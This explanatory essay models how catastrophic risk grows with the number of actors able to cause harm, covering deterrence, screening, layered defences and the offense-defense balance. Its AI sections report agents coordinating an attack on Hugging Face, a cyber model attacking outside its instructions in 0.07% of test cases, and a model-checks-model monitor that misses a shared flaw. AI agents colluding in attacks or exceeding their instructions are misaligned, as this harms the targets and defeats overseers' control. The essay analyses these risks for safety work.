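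A simple model with invented numbers shows how both men could be right. Suppose each nuclear state has a 0.05% chance a year of causing a catastrophe by accident, whatever other states do. A lone nuclear state would also have a 1% chance a year of causing one deliberately, and each additional nuclear state would halve that chance for all of them.

| Nuclear states | Deliberate catastrophes per 1,000 years | Accidental ones per 1,000 years | Total |
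|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 20 | almost none | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | almost none | 25 | 25 |

As states are added, the total risk falls while deterrence is still reducing deliberate attacks, then rises once accidents make up nearly all of the remaining risk. The turning point of seven states depends entirely on the assumed numbers. More states might also mean more false alarms, which would raise each state's accident rate.

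Game theorists have reached similar results. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker argued in 1982 that the chance of a conflict between two countries turning nuclear falls to zero once every country has the weapons. In their argument, the danger comes from pairs in which only one side can retaliate with nuclear weapons. With nine nuclear states among 193 countries, there are 9 × 184, or 1,656, such pairs, and each new nuclear state adds to the number until about half of all countries have the weapons. Even if universal possession were safe, the transition to it could be dangerous. This may be why they defended only selective proliferation, in which states that face a nuclear rival acquire weapons of their own. In 1996, Brito and Intriligator argued more generally that an extra nuclear state doesn't necessarily raise the probability of war. These arguments concern deliberate attack and don't address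 the accidents Sagan describes.

The historical record can't settle the matter either. The great powers have not fought a general war since 1945, but if such wars used to occur once every 40 years on average, an 81-year gap would happen by chance about 13% of the time. Waltz himself attributed part of the peace to the Cold War's division of power between two superpowers.

Waltz later argued that even a nuclear exchange would probably stay small, because a few warheads would shock both sides into stopping. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* calls this a world of "safety nets beneath safety nets". The nets help much less if they share a cause of failure. Three nets that each fail one time in ten would all fail one time in a thousand if they were independent, but could all fail as often as one time in ten if the same panic or broken communications caused every failure.

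### Why deterrence may not protect against individuals

Waltz's case depends on two claims about attackers. He argues that a state firing a nuclear weapon "could not be sure of remaining unidentified", but this may not hold for a person who acts in secret. He also argues that "rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule", but a person who wants to die has no such wish.

Fear of being wrongly blamed may also restrain people less in a large group. Waltz thought that a nuclear Libya would have to be careful even in what it said, because the victim of somebody else's anonymous attack might blame Libya and strike it. That fear makes sense when there are only a handful of suspects. If 100,000 people could carry out an attack, each has little reason to expect blame for someone else's, and investigators have far more people to check.

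Ordinary criminal punishment still deters some individuals. In the earlier example of ten thousand people, malice made up a tenth of the risk, recklessness three tenths and mistaken judgement the rest. If the threat of prison prevented nine tenths of the recklessness and half of the malice, the total rate would fall by about a third. It wouldn't prevent the mistakes, because people who think an act is safe don't expect to be punished for it. This deterrence comes from police and courts, not from the other capable actors, so it doesn't grow with N.

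Woods traces the optimistic view of nuclear proliferation to the French strategist Pierre Gallois, who argued around 1960 that any state able to retaliate with nuclear weapons would be safe from attack. But Gallois also wanted a "double-check" system that would let the United States block improper use. A state that needs another's consent to launch can't cause a catastrophe on its own, so under this system more countries could have held nuclear weapons without a matching rise in N.

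A larger N can also make each actor less careful, because someone who expects a rival to take a dangerous step anyway has less reason to refrain. Shovelain and Turchin give the example of the first atomic test. They say American scientists went ahead despite a calculated chance of igniting the atmosphere, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to run the same experiment eventually. The physicists had concluded that ignition was all but impossible, which weakens the example, but the same reasoning could be much more dangerous when catastrophe is more likely.

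### How one disaster changes the chance of the next

One catastrophe can also change the risk from the remaining actors. Suppose catastrophes occur at a total rate of 0.02 a year until the first one frightens governments into imposing controls that cut the rate to a tenth. The expected number over a century falls from two to about one, but the chance of at least one stays at 86%, because the controls come only after the first.

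Smaller disasters can give a warning in time to prevent a catastrophe. Under the power law that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for biological attacks, with an exponent of 0.5, attacks that kill at least 10,000 people are about 32 times as common as those that kill at least ten million. If the first attack to kill at least 10,000 people always led to controls that worked perfectly, a catastrophe could happen only if that first attack killed at least ten million, and the chance of that is about 3%. Shovelain and Turchin cite a less favourable estimate, by Wells, that smaller catastrophes are only two or three times as probable as larger ones. In that case, the larger one would come first between a quarter and a third of the time.

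Both calculations assume that a smaller disaster leads to effective controls, which is far from certain, and that there is time to act before the larger one. If N doubles every couple of years, the two disasters may come close together.

Imitation makes attacks cluster. If each attack inspires half of another on average, each original attack leads to an average of two in total, counting itself, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. If the total rate is 0.1 attacks a year, including copycats, original attacks happen at a rate of only 0.05. The chance of at least one original attack in a given year is then 4.9%, instead of the 9.5% chance of an attack if all were independent, but each outbreak is twice as large on average. If each attack inspired one or more others on average, the series could continue until the willing attackers ran out. Nobody knows how many others an attack on this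 scale would inspire.

A catastrophe can also kill potential attackers. Cooper (2013) argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that every civilisation capable of space travel will soon learn to redesign its own biology, and that some individual will then destroy the civilisation. Yet Sotos reports that Cooper's simulation, which began with a very high rate of attacks, took an average of 8,000 years to reach extinction. The most likely explanation is that each attack left fewer people to carry out the next.

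A simpler example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of launching an attack, every attack kills half the people alive, and there are no births.

| People alive | Expected attacks a year | Average wait for the next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 9 hours |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 year |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 100 years |
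| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

The population falls to a thousandth of its starting size in about one year, but falling by another factor of a thousand takes about a thousand years. Real survivors would have children in that time, and might lose the laboratories and industry needed for another attack. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* notes that societies have recovered from epidemics that killed as much as half of their population, but warns that future epidemics could be worse and affect the whole world.

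So a long time to extinction doesn't rule out smaller catastrophes much sooner. In the example, the first attack comes within hours on average and kills five billion people.

### Copies of one AI model

Copies of an AI model are an unusually clear example of the problem of common causes. A developer can run a million copies with the same weights, and each counts as a capable actor if it could cause a catastrophe without anyone's consent. But a dangerous flaw in one copy is in all the others, so the copies are far from independent.

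Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of containing a dangerous flaw, and each copy of a flawed model has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The average p is then one in a million. The table compares copies of this model with the same number of independent systems, each with a p of one in a million.

| Systems running | Chance of a catastrophe in a year, independent systems | Chance, copies of one model | Expected catastrophes if the model is flawed |
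|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 0.1% | 10,000 |

The chance that copies of a model cause a catastrophe can't exceed the chance that the model is flawed, however many copies are running. The chance of at least one catastrophe therefore depends more on the number of different models than on the number of copies. Ten developers who each released four new models a year would release 40 models in total. If each model had a 0.1% chance of being flawed and the flaws were independent, the chance of at least one flawed model would be about 4%. Flaws in different models may not be independent either, since developers use similar data and methods.

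Copies of a model aren't perfectly alike, because they receive different instructions, use different tools and work for different people. A rare combination of circumstances might trigger harmful behavior in one copy and no others. The people who use the copies also have their own intentions, so a thousand malicious users of one model are still a thousand separate actors.

A plan that needs ten people to agree is less likely to go ahead than a plan that needs one, because any of the ten may lose their nerve or go to the police. Ten copies of an AI model may all agree for the same reason, so a plan that needs all ten could be almost as likely to go ahead as a plan that needs one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the same attack on the AI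 company Hugging Face. The agents were exchanging messages, so shared dispositions may be only part of the explanation.

Using one copy to check another has the same problem. An independent reviewer that missed one harmful act in a hundred would cut the risk a hundredfold, but a reviewer with the same flaw as the system it checks might miss every harmful act the flaw causes.

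## What would keep the total from rising

If N grows tenfold, the total rate, Np, stays level only if the average p falls to a tenth. Each actor's p depends on how often the actor does something dangerous, how often that leads to a harmful event, and what share of such events grow into catastrophes. The total rate is therefore

N × attempts per actor × chance of success × share that become catastrophes

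An attempt here includes a dangerous act by someone who means no harm. A tenfold fall in any of the last three factors offsets a tenfold rise in N. Cutting each of the three to a little under half its value has the same effect, because 2.15 × 2.15 × 2.15 is about 10. Deterrence and the remedies for the unilateralist's curse reduce attempts, physical security lowers the chance of success, and vaccines reduce the share of outbreaks that become catastrophes.

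In GovAI's estimates, risk rises sevenfold after AI crosses both thresholds. Lowering the chance of success could undo that rise on its own only if the share of attacks that cause an epidemic fell from 20% to about 3%.

A barrier that stops 99% of dangerous actors divides their contribution to the total by 100, which offsets a single hundredfold rise in N. The table assumes that N doubles every two years.

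| Share of dangerous actors stopped | Rise in N that this offsets | Time until the total is back where it started |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2 years |
| 90% | 10-fold | 6.6 years |
| 99% | 100-fold | 13 years |
| 99.9% | 1,000-fold | 20 years |

After that, the total keeps rising as fast as before. To hold it level indefinitely, p would have to fall by 29% every year.

A barrier that stops 99% of actors may stop much less than 99% of the risk, because it usually stops the least capable. If the 1% who get past it account for half of the total rate, the barrier only halves the rate, which offsets a single doubling of N.

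### Layers with a shared weakness

Several modest barriers can stop as many attempts as one very good barrier, as long as they fail independently. If each barrier stops 90% of attempts but 2% of attackers know a way past all of them, for example through an official who can overrule every check, then adding more barriers of this kind won't stop that 2%.

| Layers | Attempts that get through, independent layers | Attempts that get through, with the shared weakness |
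|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

At least 2% of attempts get through, however many layers there are. With three layers in place, adding a fourth would reduce the share of attempts that gets through by only about 4%, while halving the shared weakness would nearly halve it.

The weakness might also let everyone through the barriers at once. If all the layers had a 2% chance each year of failing together, the average leak would be the same, but nearly all the risk would fall in one year out of 50. In that year the world would have no protection, and N might by then have grown a thousandfold behind the barriers.

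### Finding 20 people among 20 million

A government could try to find the dangerous actors before they act. GovAI estimates that 20 million science graduates could afford the equipment for a biological attack. If one in a million of them is dangerous, which is Bostrom's guess for the whole population, a government has to find 20 people.

Suppose it has a test that catches 99% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. No known test comes close to this. It would probably catch all 20, but it would also flag about 200,000 innocent people, so only about one in 10,000 flagged people would be dangerous. Investigating each case for 20 hours would take four million hours, or more than 2,000 people working for a year.

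Further tests help if their errors are independent. A second test of the same quality would leave about 2,000 innocent people under suspicion, and a third would leave about 20, at which point roughly half of the remaining suspects would be dangerous. But tests often look at the same signs, so they can wrongly flag the same people. If a tenth of the 200,000 would fail every test, perhaps because they study dangerous diseases for a living, 20,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion however many tests followed.

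A flagged person is more likely to be dangerous if the government tests fewer innocent people. If all 20 dangerous people had to apply for something that only 20,000 people ever request, the first test would flag them and about 200 innocent applicants, so one flagged person in 11 would be dangerous. Checks on access to a scarce tool can therefore be far more accurate than surveillance of a whole profession. The near-total surveillance that Bostrom considers for a world where mass destruction is easy would fall almost entirely on harmless people.

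### Defences that work against everyone

Screening affects only the people it examines. A vaccine or a repaired software flaw protects against everyone who might use that means of harm, including people no government has heard of. It also protects against mistakes. In the earlier example of ten thousand people, a perfect screen for malice removed a tenth of the total rate. A defence that kept half of all harmful events from becoming catastrophes would halve that rate.

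A defence lowers the total less if attackers can switch to another method. If a vaccine completely defeated one disease but half of the attackers could switch to another disease that worked just as well, the total rate would only halve. A flaw in a defence that everyone relies on would also help every attacker at once.

Funding for defence tends to rise once a danger is visible. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) cites research showing that the US National Institutes of Health spends more on diseases that kill more Americans, and that its funding for infectious disease rose sharply after AIDS appeared and again in response to fears of bioterrorism. About 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 concerned COVID-19. This kind of response could help limit the risk if the first attack is small enough to serve as a warning.

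### When both sides spend more

Attackers also improve, so a defence that works today may fail when both sides have better tools. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who gains when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its models of invasions and of some cyberattacks, the attacker gains at first and the defender later.

Their cyberattack model concerns software flaws that attackers find before defenders do. Suppose a program has V flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and repairs D, each at random. The attacker can then expect to hold this many flaws that still work:

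A × (V − D) ÷ V

With 100 flaws, the result depends on how many each side finds.

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender have each found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so the defender's repairs rarely help. Once the defender has found nearly all the flaws, the attacker has almost none left to use.

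An attacker remains capable as long as they hold at least one working flaw. Suppose 1,000 attackers each find ten of the 100 flaws at random. If the defender has repaired 50 flaws, about 999 attackers still hold a working one. If the defender has repaired 90, about 670 do, so repairing 90% of the flaws removes only about a third of the attackers. If the defender has repaired 99, about 100 attackers still hold a working flaw.

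Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Full protection at any point must stop an attack there, and the defender must be able to afford full protection everywhere. At lower levels of spending, the attacker must be able to find gaps, and getting through one must be enough to do significant harm. In 1940, France had fortified only part of its eastern border, and Germany attacked through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

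They think missile defence is probably an exception, because interceptors would get in one another's way before there were enough of them to block every missile. If each interceptor independently has an even chance of hitting its target, and three are aimed at each of ten missiles, an average of 1.25 missiles get through. With ten times as many missiles and interceptors, 12.5 get through. Keeping the average at 1.25 against 100 missiles would take about 630 interceptors, 21 times the original 30.

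The paper leaves attacks with pathogens to future work. A vaccine protects against only one disease, so relying on vaccines may resemble missile defence. Cleaner indoor air, which would hinder many airborne diseases, looks more like a wall, though nobody knows how complete its protection could be.

Even for software, defenders may not gain the later advantage. They never gain it if programmers add new flaws faster than defenders remove old ones. They gain it sooner if both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws.

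### Three holders or thirty million

Reducing N lowers the total only if p doesn't rise enough to offset it. Three actors who each have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe give a total rate of 0.03 a year, and so do 30 million actors who each have a one-in-a-billion chance. The median wait is about 23 years in both cases. Taking a dangerous technology away from those 30 million people and entrusting it to three institutions would not reduce the risk if each institution had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe.

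A few powerful holders could have a high p. Armies or governments caused every man-made catastrophe so far that killed ten million people. The only country to use nuclear weapons in war did so when no other country had them. The sole holder of a decisive weapon could also use it to rule others without killing ten million people, and the total rate leaves out that harm.

A few holders are much easier to control than millions. If each of the three needed the agreement of an independent second party, who would wrongly agree one time in ten, the total rate would fall from 0.03 to 0.003. Reaching that rate with 30 million people would require an average p of one in ten billion, which nobody could verify.

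Restricting a technology may also work only for a while. In a passage Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for "perhaps half a decade". If N would otherwise double every two years, five years of secrecy would prevent a nearly sixfold rise.

### Restricting GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions

OpenAI is trying to limit the number of attackers while still helping defenders. In September 2026 it restricted the strongest cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). On 5 November it announced a version of Astra trained, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by the researchers using it.

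Access is now widening. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that selected customers of Daybreak Red, a programme for approved security testers, can use the new model first, and that OpenAI plans to extend it to everyone in that programme. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that Daybreak as a whole has "thousands" of security professionals. OpenAI can monitor these users and block dangerous requests, so they don't all count towards N. N depends on how often that monitoring fails and how often someone steals an approved user's account.

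The model could also act on its own. In a test that tempted it to attack a system outside its instructions, it refrained 99.93% of the time without added safety instructions and 100% with them. A failure rate of 0.07% would mean 700 unauthorised attacks in a million such situations, though few would likely do great harm.

Early results suggest that defenders still have many flaws to find. The model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which its developers had already searched with several generations of AI models. OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and preparing patches for 948 possible flaws, or less than $1,300 per flaw. An attacker with an equally good model could search just as cheaply.

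A head start for defenders could therefore matter a great deal. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model with 100 flaws, the attacker holds 25 working flaws on average if both sides have found 50. If restricted access lets defenders find 90 while the attacker finds ten, that average falls to one. But the restrictions also slow some defenders. According to The Vanguard USA, security researchers complain that limits on the defensive tier of OpenAI's Daybreak put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Daybreak also offers defenders $1 billion in credits, but only to those OpenAI approves.

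### What slower science would cost

A broader way to limit N would be to slow the research that gives people the ability to cause a catastrophe. Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, calculated under what conditions that would be worthwhile. He assumed that around 2038 science will begin to let small groups make dangerous new viruses, and that pausing science for a year would delay this by a year. The pause would also mean losing a year of progress in income and health.

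He introduces the calculation with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. Let d be the extra chance of dying each year once the danger begins. An extra year of danger costs 2d lifetimes, because a child who dies will never have the grandchild. A year of science improves the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The costs and benefits balance when

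d = (0.125% + 0.261%) ÷ 2

which is about 0.19%.

Clancy's full model is less favorable to science. He assumes that discoveries take 74 years on average to benefit people around the world, and that each year there is a 2% chance the world changes too much for past trends to apply, so he gives less weight to distant years. The break-even value of d falls to between 0.13% and 0.15%. With eight billion people, that means about 10 to 12 million extra deaths a year, or roughly one catastrophe every year. By this calculation, a general pause would be worthwhile only if science became extremely dangerous.

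The forecasts he uses are well below that level. They come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters debated long-term dangers. By his reading, the specialists' answers imply an extra yearly risk of death of 0.0385%, or about three million deaths a year on average, and the superforecasters' answers imply 0.0021%, or about 170,000. In his preferred version of the model, if the specialists are right, a dollar spent on science does 48 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If the superforecasters are right, it does 68 times as much.

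The risk of extinction could reverse this result, because extinction would also destroy everything people might achieve later. Clancy estimates that the yearly risk of extinction from engineered viruses is one in 4,375 based on the specialists' forecasts, and one in 625,000 based on the superforecasters'. With the specialists' figure, a pause is worthwhile if the future beyond the period he can forecast is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. With the superforecasters' figure, that future would have to be worth more than roughly 20,000 to 90,000 years.

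Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, partly because biosecurity experts surveyed for a 2014 report expected between 1.2 and 5.4 biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, and only one seems to have happened. He also thinks that the necessary discoveries may already exist, so a pause could come too late, or that faster science might end the dangerous period sooner. Altogether, he estimates about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He acknowledges that this doesn't settle the matter, because the losses in that case could be enormous.

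Clancy's calculation values science as a whole, so it is a poor guide to the effects of access to any one dangerous capability. A single technique might provide a tiny part of the benefits and much of the risk. He recommends funding both faster science and specific protections, and accepts that some fields, such as research that gives viruses new abilities, may need separate treatment.
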